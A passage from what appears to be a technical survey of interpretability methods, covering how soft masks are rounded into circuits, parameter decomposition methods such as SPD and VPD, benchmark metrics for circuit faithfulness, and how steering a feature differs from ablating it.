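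3. Stretch the result to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, with s′ = 1.2s − 0.1.
4. Clip it, with z = min(1, max(0, s′)).

A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, but stretching and clipping its output lets the mask take these values exactly. At log α = 0, about 95% of draws fall strictly between 0 and 1. At log α = 3, 71% of draws are exactly 1 and almost none are 0, and at log α = −3 the proportions are reversed.

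The sparsity penalty should depend on how many edges remain. That number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Its expected value does, because the formula above makes the probability that z is greater than zero a smooth function of log α:

sigmoid(1.5 × (log α + 2.4)).

Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of edges that remain, and thus the sparsity, the share of edges removed. Training minimises the KL divergence plus

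λ₁ × (t − sparsity) + λ₂ × (t − sparsity)²,

where t is a target that rises gradually from zero. Gradient ascent adjusts λ₁ and λ₂, so the pressure grows for as long as the sparsity falls short. Training usually ends slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues advise setting t above 1, which no circuit can reach. They also added a mask for each whole component, which multiplies the masks of its outgoing edges. With edge masks alone, training had trouble reaching high sparsity.

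After training, a threshold such as 0.5 turns the mask into a circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues' rounded circuits did well on held-out prompts. On a version of the IOI task with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. In CodeLlama-13B, a code model with 3.88 million edges, about 0.04% of the edges were enough to match the full model's performance on Boolean expressions. Rounding is therefore often harmless, but it can destroy a circuit completely.

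### An empty circuit

Suppose that any one of three interchangeable components is enough for a behaviour:

F = min(1, m₁ + m₂ + m₃).

Suppose the loss is 1 − F plus 0.1 times the sum of the masks. The masks (1, 0, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) both give F = 1 and a loss of 0.1, so minimizing the loss does not favor either. Rounding at a threshold of 0.5 leaves the first unchanged but turns the second into (0, 0, 0), an empty circuit with F = 0.

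Both (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and (1, 0, 0) sum to 1, but penalising the number of nonzero masks instead of their sum favours (1, 0, 0), which has only one. The hard concrete distribution approximates this penalty. Its noise also favours (1, 0, 0), because three fluctuating masks will often add up to less than 1, while a single mask far above the threshold stays at 1.

The choice of threshold matters too. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) also trains hard concrete masks, but its rule in effect keeps a component if its mask is more likely to be above zero than at zero. This rule would keep all of three components whose masks typically sit near ⅓, giving a circuit that works but is three times as large as necessary. The method also has masks for whole blocks, and rounding a block's mask to zero removes every neuron in the block, whatever the neuron's own mask.

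Keeping the k highest masks would solve the problem here, since any single component works. But suppose the behaviour needs one component from each of two such trios:

F = min(1, a₁ + a₂ + a₃) × min(1, b₁ + b₂ + b₃).

With masks of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 for the a's and ⅓ for each of the b's, F is 1 and the masks add up to 2. Keeping only the two components with the highest masks, a₁ and a₂, gives F = 0. The circuit of a₁ and b₁ would have worked, but it can't be found from the ranking.

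### Where a bad hard mask comes from

Similar failures occur in logic-gate networks, whose neurons each compute a Boolean function of two inputs, such as AND or OR. During training, each neuron outputs a weighted mixture of the 16 possible functions. Afterwards it keeps only the function with the largest weight. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, splits the resulting loss into three gaps, which carry over directly to masks:

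- The training gap is the loss of the trained relaxed mask minus the loss of the best relaxed mask.
- The relaxation gap is the loss of the best relaxed mask minus the loss of the best hard mask. It is never positive, because hard masks are a special case of relaxed ones.
- The discretization gap is the loss after rounding minus the loss before rounding, and it can have either sign.

Their sum is the difference between the rounded mask and the best hard mask.

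The discretization gap is the whole problem in the three-component example. A different problem arises when one component adds 2 to the metric and another subtracts 1, so that the full model scores 1. Let the loss be the distance from that score, again plus 0.1 times the sum of the masks. A mask of 0.5 on the helpful component and 0 on the other reproduces the score exactly, with a loss of 0.05. No hard mask has a loss this low, because keeping only the helpful component overshoots the score and keeping both gives a loss of 0.2.

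| | Three interchangeable components | One helpful and one opposing component |
|---|---|---|
| Trained relaxed mask | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (½, 0) |
| Loss before rounding | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Loss of the best hard mask | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Loss after rounding (keeping masks above 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Training gap | 0 | 0 |
| Relaxation gap | 0 | −0.15 |
| Discretization gap | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Sum of the gaps | 0.90 | 0.80 |

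The training gap is zero in both cases, so training longer wouldn't help. The second case is realistic because language models have heads that work against the right answer. A relaxed mask can imitate their effect by scaling down a helpful head, which adjusts the network instead of selecting part of it.

Rounding can fail even when every mask is already close to 0 or 1. Gerlach proves this for logic gates. A relaxed network can be optimal, and its choice of every gate nearly discrete, yet rounding can still leave it a fixed distance from the best discrete network. A version of the three-component example with 1,000 interchangeable components shows why. Setting every mask to 0.001 gives F = 1, but rounding sets them all to 0 and removes every component.

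Gerlach's experiments with image classifiers agree with the proof. How evenly a gate's weight was spread across functions had little relation to how much the loss changed when the gate was fixed to one of them. A gradient estimate predicted that change well when the gate was fixed to the function that already had the most weight, which usually alters the gate only slightly. When Gerlach chose the function with the best estimate, the loss could rise substantially. As in attribution patching, the gradient was reliable for small steps but not for large ones.

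A safer procedure is to round one component at a time while taking the undecided ones into account. Treat each mask as the probability of keeping its component. At each step, choose whichever option gives the lower expected loss when the remaining components are drawn at random. In the three-component example with masks of ⅓:

1. Keeping the first component gives an expected loss of 0.17 and removing it gives 0.51, so it stays.
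2. Keeping the second as well gives 0.23 and removing it gives 0.13, so it goes.
3. Keeping the third gives 0.20 and removing it gives 0.10, so it goes too.

The result is (1, 0, 0), the best possible mask. In general, the final loss is never higher than the average loss of masks drawn from these probabilities. Computing the expectations exactly requires averaging over exponentially many combinations, so Gerlach approximates them with gradients and fixes the gates gradually while the rest of the network keeps training.

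### Choosing the cut by testing it

A more common precaution is to test circuits of different sizes after training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* looks for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15 on a task. Training gives each node a number and keeps the node if that number is positive. The researchers then drop this cutoff and search for the number of nodes, k, at which the circuit just reaches the target loss. They found that k sometimes differs substantially from the number of nodes kept at the end of training.

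This method already uses zeros and ones in the forward pass, so soft masks can't be the cause. One likely reason is that training minimises a weighted sum of loss and circuit size, which need not be lowest exactly at the target loss. The search halves the range of possible sizes with each test, so 10,000 nodes would take about 14 tests. It assumes that adding nodes lowers the loss, but interactions between components can make this false.

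The researchers also found that the rounded models' predictions were often poorly calibrated. They corrected this by rescaling and shifting the final logits, but say it is unclear whether this is principled in general. They ran 256 pruning jobs to tune the settings for each combination of model and task, and the early results were usually poor. The final circuits were much smaller than those from gradient attribution at every target loss, but much of that success may depend on the tuning.

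Searching harder for the circuit with the highest total score is less useful. A circuit made of edges has to be connected, since an edge contributes nothing if its source receives no input. The usual algorithm works backwards from the output and adds the highest-scoring edges that lead to parts already in the circuit. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced it with integer linear programming, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score, using scores from integrated gradients. The resulting circuits had much higher total scores but were hardly more faithful.

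Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores don't match the edges' true importance. On the IOI task in GPT-2, the scores also changed sign between samples of the data for 9.1% of edges with nonzero average scores. Even perfect scores for single edges would leave out interactions between edges.

### Training with hard masks

Another remedy is to use the hard mask during training, so that there is nothing left to round. A step function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradients can't train it. A straight-through estimator gets around this by using

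m + stop(hard mask − m),

where "stop" means that the backward pass treats the bracket as a constant. The value is exactly the hard mask, but the gradient is that of the relaxed mask m. *SafeSeek* (2026), which searches for the circuits behind safety behaviour, adopts this approach on the grounds that rounding afterwards makes the tested network inconsistent with the trained one.

The two trios show the advantage. If training keeps only a₁ and a₂, F is immediately 0. The gradient is 1 for each of the b's and 0 for the a's, so the b's rise until one of them enters the circuit. With the relaxed mask, F was already 1, so training had no error to correct.

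Suppose the three interchangeable components have equal masks just below the threshold, so the circuit is empty. Each component's gradient correctly indicates that adding it would help, so all three masks rise and the components enter together. Each is then unnecessary given the other two, so the sparsity penalty pushes all three out again. This weakness arises because no component's gradient accounts for the other masks changing too, though random noise would normally make the masks differ.

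Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a straight-through estimator to find attention heads that affect whether a model reports a change to its own activations. In some runs they added a vector representing a concept to the activations at one of ten positions, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". The mask selected 32 heads, about 3% to 4% of each model's total. Patching these heads had a larger effect on how often the model reported a position than patching random sets of 32 heads from the same layers, and the effect persisted on new concepts. This shows that hard masks can find effective sets of heads, but not that they find better sets than soft masks, since the study didn't compare the two.

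In each run, Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling keeps some edges fully, removes others fully and gives the rest a mask drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Averaging the gradient over these intermediate values estimates the effect of removing an edge completely, as in integrated gradients, but in circuits where many other edges are also missing.

### Soft masks with a changing budget

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, take the opposite approach and keep the masks soft in both passes. Their method trains one score per component, and all scores start at zero. Each training step works as follows:

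1. Draw a budget k at random, from 1 to one less than the number of components.
2. Set each mask to sigmoid(score + c), choosing c so that the masks add up to k.
3. Run the network with these masks and compute the loss.
4. Update the scores by gradient descent.

There is no sparsity penalty. After training, the scores rank the components, and keeping the top k gives a hard circuit of any size. Each circuit contains all the smaller ones, like Russian dolls, which is where the name comes from.

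At the start, every mask equals k divided by the number of components, so varying k moves all the masks together along the diagonal of the cube, the same path that integrated gradients uses. Arora and colleagues prove that, with plain gradient descent, the expected first update is proportional to each component's integrated gradient relative to the average, with extra weight on the middle of the path. After that update, the masks begin to differ, so each gradient is computed on a network that already keeps more of some components than others.

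This removes the need to choose a threshold, but soft masks remain ambiguous. In the two-trio example, giving all six components equal scores minimises the loss at every budget. Breaking the ties at random then selects the top two components from the same trio 40% of the time. Experiments with hard masks are therefore needed to find out whether the method works on real networks.

Arora and colleagues tested two versions of their method with hard masks in the forward pass. One used the sigmoid's gradient in the backward pass, and the other passed the gradient straight to the scores. Soft masks in both passes did best on average. Both hard-mask versions produced what the paper calls pathological rankings on the IOI task in Qwen-2.5.

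One possible reason is a difference in the gradients. With soft masks, each update includes the factor m(1 − m), which is 0.25 for a mask of 0.5 but only 0.01 for a mask of 0.99. Training therefore mostly changes masks near the cutoff. Passing the gradient straight through removes this factor, so masks far from the cutoff keep changing too. But the other hard version kept the sigmoid's gradient and failed on the same task, so the missing factor can't be the whole explanation.

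One failure on one task doesn't settle the question. The weight-sparse transformers paper reports the opposite result. Hard concrete masks couldn't beat the paper's method, which uses hard masks in the forward pass. The two studies used different models, different definitions of a component and different amounts of tuning.

Another option is to harden soft masks gradually during training. In one method that Arora and colleagues used for comparison, each mask is sigmoid(score / temperature), and the temperature falls from 50 to 0.1, so a score of 0.5 gives a mask of 0.50 at the start and 0.99 at the end. This method and hard concrete masks both need a new training run for each circuit size. Testing them over a full range of sizes took about 50 times as much computation as Matryoshka attribution, and both scored lower.

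The separately trained masks were nearly nested anyway. On average, the larger masks contained 97% of the smaller masks' components with the falling temperature and 90% with hard concrete masks. Requiring a single ranking therefore seems to exclude few good circuits.

### What the benchmark rewards

Matryoshka attribution leads the MIB benchmark with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Every circuit in this comparison has a hard mask, so the result is good evidence that soft training can produce useful hard circuits, but weaker evidence that these circuits reproduce what the model does.

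Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and summarise the curve of faithfulness against size in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. CPR favours components that help with the task, while CMD favours circuits that behave like the full model. The leaderboard scores of 5.6 and 1.95 are CPR values.

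Faithfulness can exceed 1, as it did for GIM's circuits, because a logit difference has no upper limit. Suppose the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's is 3 for the full model and −3 for the empty circuit. A circuit with a difference of 9 then has a faithfulness of (9 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 2.

A method can therefore have a high CPR even when its circuits are poor. If a method's circuits match the model exactly at every size, its CPR is 1 and its CMD is 0. Another method's circuits might have a faithfulness of 0 up to 10% of the network, 3 at 20% and 50%, and 1 for the full network. Its CPR would be 2.05, about twice as high, even though its small circuits are useless and its larger ones exaggerate the behaviour. Its CMD would be 1.35, which is correctly worse than the first method's 0.

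Circuits containing 50% to 100% of the network also make up half of the area, while those containing less than 1% make up less than a hundredth. Arora and colleagues calculate that even a random ranking gains about 0.25 from the 50–100% interval, because the full network is always perfectly faithful.

Other methods besides Matryoshka attribution also reach CPR scores far above 1. In Nikankin and colleagues' tests, integrated gradients with the usual selection algorithm scored 5.6 on the IOI task in Gemma-2, and between 1.1 and 2.5 on most of the other tasks. But Matryoshka attribution was trained to maximise the logit difference, which is what CPR measures. Uniform gradient sampling is designed to match the model instead, which is why Mueller and colleagues find its weaker CPR results unsurprising. On CMD, uniform gradient sampling scored 0.03 on the IOI task in both GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, about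 as well as integrated gradients (0.03 and 0.02). It did worse on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, scoring 0.20 compared with 0.08. It needed too much memory to run on the two larger models.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge these problems with CPR and propose another measure, compactness. It records how often the circuit still prefers the original answer to the one that fits the counterfactual prompt, so exaggerating the preference doesn't raise the score. It also averages over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits much more weight. On this measure, Matryoshka attribution was either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component. Drawing small budgets more often put it ahead but lowered its CPR. Its advantage is therefore real but much smaller than the gap between 5.6 and 1.95 suggests.

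### Different circuits for the same task

Even a hard mask that works perfectly may not be the only one that does. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 that overlapped as little as possible. They used DiscoGP, which trains hard masks with a straight-through estimator, and added a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. Removed edges contributed zero, so they couldn't pass on information from a corrupted prompt.

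On the IOI task, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in either. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Twenty runs without the penalty, which differed only in their random starting point, produced circuits with an average accuracy of 99.95%, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them.

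Chen, Jin and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model contains many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. But in their own control experiment, removing the first circuit from the full network lowered accuracy to 46%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. Either the second circuit needs the 96 shared edges, or the rest of the network interferes with it. In both cases, it doesn't work independently once the first circuit is gone. Training also encouraged the drop in accuracy, because it penalised circuits whose removal left the behaviour intact.

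The number of possible circuits also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have to reproduce. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning several times with two objectives. When the circuits had to match the full model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, the least similar pair on the IOI task shared 34% of their combined edges. When the circuits only had to get the answer right, the least similar pair shared 6.4%. Part of the variety therefore comes from the less demanding objective, although 34% overlap is still far from a unique circuit.

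These figures help in judging comparisons between tasks. In CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues found one circuit for prompts with an instruction and another for prompts with worked examples. They concluded that the mechanisms overlap substantially, because 62.7% of the smaller circuit's edges were also in the larger one. The shared edges make up at most 46% of all the edges in the two circuits combined, which is somewhat above the lowest overlap between two runs on the same task in GPT-2. Repeated runs on each task in CodeLlama would show how much overlap to expect from one mechanism.

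An extremely small circuit shows how a mask can work for the wrong reason. Chen, Jin and colleagues intersected many IOI circuits, searched what remained, and found three edges that were enough for 86.7% accuracy. The edges lead from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. In the intact model, L10H7 is one of the two heads that suppress words already in the text.

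The wiring suggests how three edges can do the task. L10H7's queries and keys receive no information, so the head attends equally to every position. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John appears twice and Mary once. A head that suppresses every name it attends to will suppress John more, which leaves Mary as the more likely answer. This rule gives the right answer but is very different from the name-copying mechanism that Wang and colleagues found.

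The task may also combine several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises standard methods for averaging over all examples and returning a single circuit, without checking whether the model handles the examples in the same way. When Chen, Jin and colleagues excluded the three edges, circuits for the whole IOI task averaged only 52.3% accuracy. But when they split the prompts by the order of the names, they found small, accurate circuits without those edges for each group.

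### Masks on random networks

Chen, Jin and colleagues explain the variety with a counting argument. If each edge contributes roughly additively to the answer, a circuit's output is roughly the sum of its edges' contributions. A network has so many subsets of edges that some very different ones must have nearly the same sum. For example, 20 contributions between −1 and 1 have 1,048,576 subsets, whose sums all fall within a range at most 20 wide. Dividing that range into steps of 0.01 puts more than 500 subsets in each step on average. Small differences between sums don't matter as long as the right answer still scores highest.

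This argument doesn't depend on the contributions having come from training. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues showed this in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020). They left the weights of a large image classifier at their random starting values and trained only a mask, using a straight-through estimator. The resulting subnetwork classified ImageNet photographs as accurately as a smaller network with trained weights. Since the weights were never trained, the ability must have come from the mask.

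A circuit search in a language model has much less freedom. Ramanujan and colleagues chose among millions of weights using more than a million labelled images, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues chose among about 32,000 edges of GPT-2 using at most a few hundred examples for most tasks. A circuit that also works on new prompts is unlikely to be purely a product of the search. But because it could be, good performance under a hard mask proves only that the selected parts can do the task when the others are replaced in a particular way, not that the intact model uses those parts to do it.

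Zou and colleagues compared a trained mask with random sets of the same size, but that comparison doesn't rule this out because the random sets were not optimised. A stricter control would run the same mask search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search finds equally small and accurate circuits there, the mask reflects the search more than the model.

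## Can components be defined so that partial and full removal agree?

Circuit searches and pruning estimate the effect of removing a network's existing heads, neurons or edges. Parameter decomposition instead rewrites the network's weights as a sum of new components, which are trained so that, on any given input, most of them can be partly or fully removed without changing the output.

### Splitting up the weights

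*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all the weights as one vector θ and splits it into components that add up to θ. Each input should need as few components as possible, and each component should be simple, meaning that it spans few layers and few directions. For example, a component could store a single fact in weights scattered over several layers.

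Braun and colleagues require the output to stay the same when any combination of the unneeded components is removed, fully or partly. If they only tested removing all of the unneeded components completely, the test would allow components that reveal nothing about how the original network works. Their counterexample is a set of unrelated networks, each specialised in one of the original network's tasks, plus a last component equal to θ minus their sum. These components add up to θ, and each input needs only one of them. They fail the stricter requirement because bringing back half of the last component would normally ruin the output.

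Checking every combination is impossible, so APD estimated each component's importance from the gradient of the outputs with respect to the weights:

importance of component P = root mean square, over all outputs, of (gradient of that output · P).

It then ran the network with only the k highest-scoring components and trained them to match the original output. The scoring is attribution patching applied to weights instead of activations, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that it fails in the same way when attention is saturated. Errors also do more harm here than in a circuit search, because a wrong score causes the wrong component to be trained to match the output.

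APD's results also depended heavily on k. In a toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, APD split the output matrix into about 100 components, one for each function. Its successor, introduced in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), found 50 components that always act together and so form a single mechanism. Bushnaq et al. think this result is right and attribute APD's to a poor choice of k.

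### A range of harmless masks

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaces the gradient score with actual removals. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices U Vᵀ, each of which projects the activations onto one direction V and outputs a multiple of U. These matrices take far less memory than APD's components, which were each as large as the whole network.

Each component c has a causal importance g between 0 and 1, which depends on the input. During training, SPD multiplies the component by a random mask:

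m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

The mask therefore lies between g and 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays in full, and one with an importance of 0 can have any strength. An importance of 0.95 means that removing up to 5% of the component should be harmless. Measuring these values directly would take too many runs, so a small network for each component learns to predict them. The training loss is

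Components can be defined by training them to minimize the loss (original weights − sum of components)² + β₁ × (change in output under random masks) + β₂ × (the same with one layer masked at a time) + β₃ × Σ gᵖ.

Without the last term, setting every importance to 1 would be a perfect solution. Together, the terms push each importance down to the lowest value at which the output is still preserved. Because r is almost never exactly zero, even a component with an importance of 0 is usually active in the run and receives a gradient, so training can raise the importance if 0 was wrong.

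In this setup, the three interchangeable components whose masks only had to add up to 1 can each have an importance of ⅓. Every permitted mask is then at least ⅓, so the behaviour always stays intact. Rounding every importance above zero up to 1 is safe whenever the condition holds, because the resulting mask is itself permitted, but rounding at 0.5 is not guaranteed to be safe.

Rounding up keeps all three components, though, and the exponent p determines whether training concentrates the importance on one of them instead. With p = 2, the penalty is 0.33 for (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and 1 for (1, 0, 0), which favours spreading importance across components. With p = 0.4, the penalties are 1.93 and 1, so concentrating it on one component gives the lower penalty. The later language-model version starts with p = 2, where optimisation is easier, and lowers it to 0.4 during training.

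### What random masks missed

SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks but had problems on language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that the error can be low under random masks but much larger under the worst permitted mask. Suppose 1,000 components are judged unimportant, but half of them each raise a logit by 0.01 and the other half each lower it by 0.01. Under random masks these effects nearly cancel, and the logit typically changes by about 0.09. If a mask removes only the 500 components that raise the logit, the logit falls by 5.

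Random masks also rarely come close to fully removing all the unimportant components at once, because the average of 1,000 random values of r is almost always near 0.5. That may be why leaving the adversarial masks out of training did the most harm at small values of r, where these components are almost fully removed.

The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), gives equal weight to random masks and to masks chosen to increase the error. An optimiser adjusts r by gradient ascent to maximise the error, while the components are trained to reduce it. The optimiser takes three steps for each training step and carries its values of r over to the next batch, which saves computation. It can also remove any part of the weights that the components don't cover.

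The researchers decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, of which 28 million lie outside the embeddings. Of 38,912 components, 9,972 were still in use at the end of training, and on average 205 had an importance above zero at a given token. The table shows the model's prediction loss under different masks, and how far into its own training the original model had reached the same loss:

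| Masks | Prediction loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components present | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random, between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Hard, keeping every g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Equal to g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Hard, keeping every g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Random partial removal raises the loss by 0.13, which is close to the 0.23 increase from fully removing every component with zero importance. Rounding up does better than rounding at 0.5, as the theory predicts. With hard masks, however, the model predicts text only as well as the original did after about a tenth of its training (last column).

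The effect of the worst permitted masks depends on how long the optimiser searches for them. Random masks on a random selection of matrices gave a KL divergence from the original output of 0.24. The worst masks found gave 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant components are therefore essential to the model.

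Training on many kinds of removal still has a clear benefit, as a comparison of VPD with transcoders shows. Transcoders replace each MLP layer with a wider layer of learned features. Those trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when they were also tested on its activations, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when each one received the output of the transcoders before it. VPD raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in both settings.

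The choice of masks also determines how large a circuit appears to be. For the prompt "< u , v", which the model should complete with ">", a search that set the masks equal to g found a circuit of 14 components. The circuit gave the right answer under those masks but failed completely under adversarial ones. A mask trained only on its own output can fail in the same way, because its training never involves partly restoring the removed components.

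### Deleting components from the model

The researchers also removed individual components from the full model on this prompt. Removing one MLP component lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, removing a different one lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046.

Methods that remove weight components still have to choose a replacement value, because deleting a component sets its contribution to zero. In the last attention layer, the circuit had three output components at the final token. Removing two of them lowered the probability only to 0.498, but removing the third essentially destroyed the prediction. The researchers suspect that the third component mainly sets the typical size of the activations and does no sophisticated computation. That would be the same kind of constant offset that makes zero ablation misleading for heads and neurons.

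Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, deleted components to erase something a model had memorised. Their model had 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, and it completed "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They decomposed only what the model uses on these two prompts and left everything else in one large remainder per matrix. On the two prompts, adversarial masks could remove the remainder, so the small components had to produce the completions without it. On ordinary text, the remainder stayed in place, and training penalised small components that interfered.

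This produced 248 components. Deleting the components specific to one prompt completely suppressed that prompt's completion and left the output on other text almost unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.01. A decomposition trained on the two prompts alone also reproduced the completions, but deleting any of its components badly damaged the output on other text. The two prompts produce activations in only a few directions, so training left the components arbitrary in all the others. A decomposition trained on general text has the same weakness on any kind of input missing from that text.

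Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, encountered a related problem when they decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences about athletes. Suppressing one or two directions in the first MLP layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete, with little effect on the other. But they warn that with so little data, unused components can take on computation that the original model never performed. To discourage this, they replaced only some of the layers at a time during training.

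Broader abilities are harder to remove. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 1,638 components that the four-layer model uses on CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. They couldn't simply delete them all, because the model also uses many of them on other text. Deleting single components chosen for being specific to CSS made the model worse at CSS without changing its performance on other languages. These deletions were precise, but they don't show that the whole ability can be removed.

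### Where the condition falls short

Even a perfect decomposition would make partial and full removal agree only for components that the input doesn't need. If a component has an importance of 1, its only permitted mask is 1, so training doesn't constrain what happens at lower values. The slope at the intact network can therefore miss most of the damage from removing the component, as it did for the sigmoid curve. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses gradients to trace how the important components affect one another, and warns that saturated attention also distorts these estimates.

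The condition may be too strict for unneeded components. Toy models can hold more circuits than they have neurons, but each idle circuit adds a little noise. The 1,000 components in the earlier example could all be idle circuits. An optimiser could still move the logit by 5 by removing only those that push it in one direction, so full robustness would require marking idle circuits as important. To keep the optimiser from tailoring removals this closely to each sequence, the VPD evaluation uses the same values of r for every sequence in a batch. The researchers say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which removals someone would realistically carry out. This is sensible for editing, but it leaves unclear how much the failure at 320 steps matters.

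A mechanism may also need several rank-one components, and the optimiser can remove one of them while keeping the others. The mechanism could then fail the test even if removing all of it would be harmless.

In VPD, a single transformer predicts the importance values from the activations at every layer and position, including later tokens. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, some 19 times the number of weights being decomposed. A network that large could pick whichever components give the right output on each input. The random and adversarial masks make this difficult because they can restore a component with an importance of 0 at any strength. But the failures under longer searches show that the zeros are not reliable when many are taken together.

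Repeated VPD runs don't learn the same components either. When the researchers matched each component to its closest counterpart from another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) raises the question of whether a learned decomposition reflects the model's computation or the training objective. One response, in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), is to learn the weight components together with the activation features they read and write.

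Redundancy is the most serious gap for anyone who wants to delete a behaviour. If two components are redundant, importances of 1 and 0 fully satisfy the condition, because the first component always stays and so no permitted mask for the second changes the output. The penalty on importance favours this solution over marking both as important, so the second component goes unnoticed.

Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed the problem in a toy transformer whose two attention layers could each copy a token without the other. The decomposition missed many of the attention components. To look for hidden duplicates in the language models, they removed each component once from the circuit alone and once from the full model. If removal hurts the circuit but not the full model, something outside the circuit is probably compensating. They found no sign of this for the numpy and pandas prompts, but some preliminary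 evidence for CSS. The test is informative for only a small fraction of components, because it requires the damage to the full model to be close to zero.

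## Does changing a feature's strength show what removing it would do?

Researchers often test a feature they find in a model's activations by amplifying it. If the model then writes more aggressively, that does not establish that the feature was why it was aggressive before. That explanation is a claim about what removing the feature would do, and amplifying it usually moves the network outside the cube, away from the corner where the feature is gone.

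### Four ways to change one direction

Let a be the activation vector, d a direction of length 1, and c = a · d the amount of d in a. Four common interventions change only this amount:

| Intervention | New activation | New amount of d |
|---|---|---|
| Adding (steering) | a + αd | c + α |
| Scaling | a + (s − 1)cd | sc |
| Setting to zero (ablation) | a − cd | 0 |
| Swapping (interchange) | a + (c′ − c)d | c′, the amount on another input |

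Scaling a feature by s = 0 ablates it, and a negative s reverses its sign. Swapping is resample ablation applied to one direction. Adding and swapping can introduce a feature into a run where it was absent, but scaling can't, because any multiple of zero is zero.

Suppose the score for a behaviour is x + y, cut off below 0 and above 1. Here x is the amount of the feature in the tested direction, and y is the same information in another part of the network. The table shows how each intervention on x changes the score for three inputs:

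| Change to x | Feature absent (x = 0, y = 0) | Feature duplicated (x = 1, y = 1) | Feature only here (x = 1, y = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Double | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Swap 0 for 1, or 1 for 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Steering has the largest possible effect when the feature is absent, even though there is nothing to remove. When the feature is only in the tested direction, removing it destroys the behaviour, but adding more has no effect because the score is already at its limit.

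The duplicated feature is the easiest to misread. Removing the direction doesn't change the behaviour, because y is enough to produce it. Subtracting 2 destroys the behaviour because it pushes x to −1, which cancels y as well. That result can be mistaken for proof that the model depends on the direction.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, in which ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on a set of inputs and steering suggests that it is sufficient in a context. By this standard, steering a feature below zero is not evidence that it is necessary.

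### Steering and removal in language models

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) studied directions linked to knowledge abstention, in which a model declines to answer about something it doesn't know, and found mismatches between the effects of installing and removing them. In Llama, installing the direction was nearly enough to cause abstention, but removing it at the token that names the entity lowered abstention by only 0.07. Gemma showed the opposite pattern. The paper acknowledges that self-repair may have hidden part of the direction's contribution in Llama.

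The size of the change also matters. Published steering of these features adds a vector about twice as long as the whole residual-stream vector, far more than the features ever vary naturally. A change that large can take effect through later computations that the features' natural values never trigger.

One way to check for this is to push equally far in other directions. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) ran this check on function vectors, which are directions meant to make a model perform a particular task. In Llama, the right vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, while four comparison directions had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the right vector had an effect of 0.544, but three vectors with a similar structure had larger effects, from 0.612 to 0.665, so the effect clearly isn't specific to the right vector. The size of the push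 alone doesn't explain the Qwen result either, because a random direction had an effect of only 0.175.

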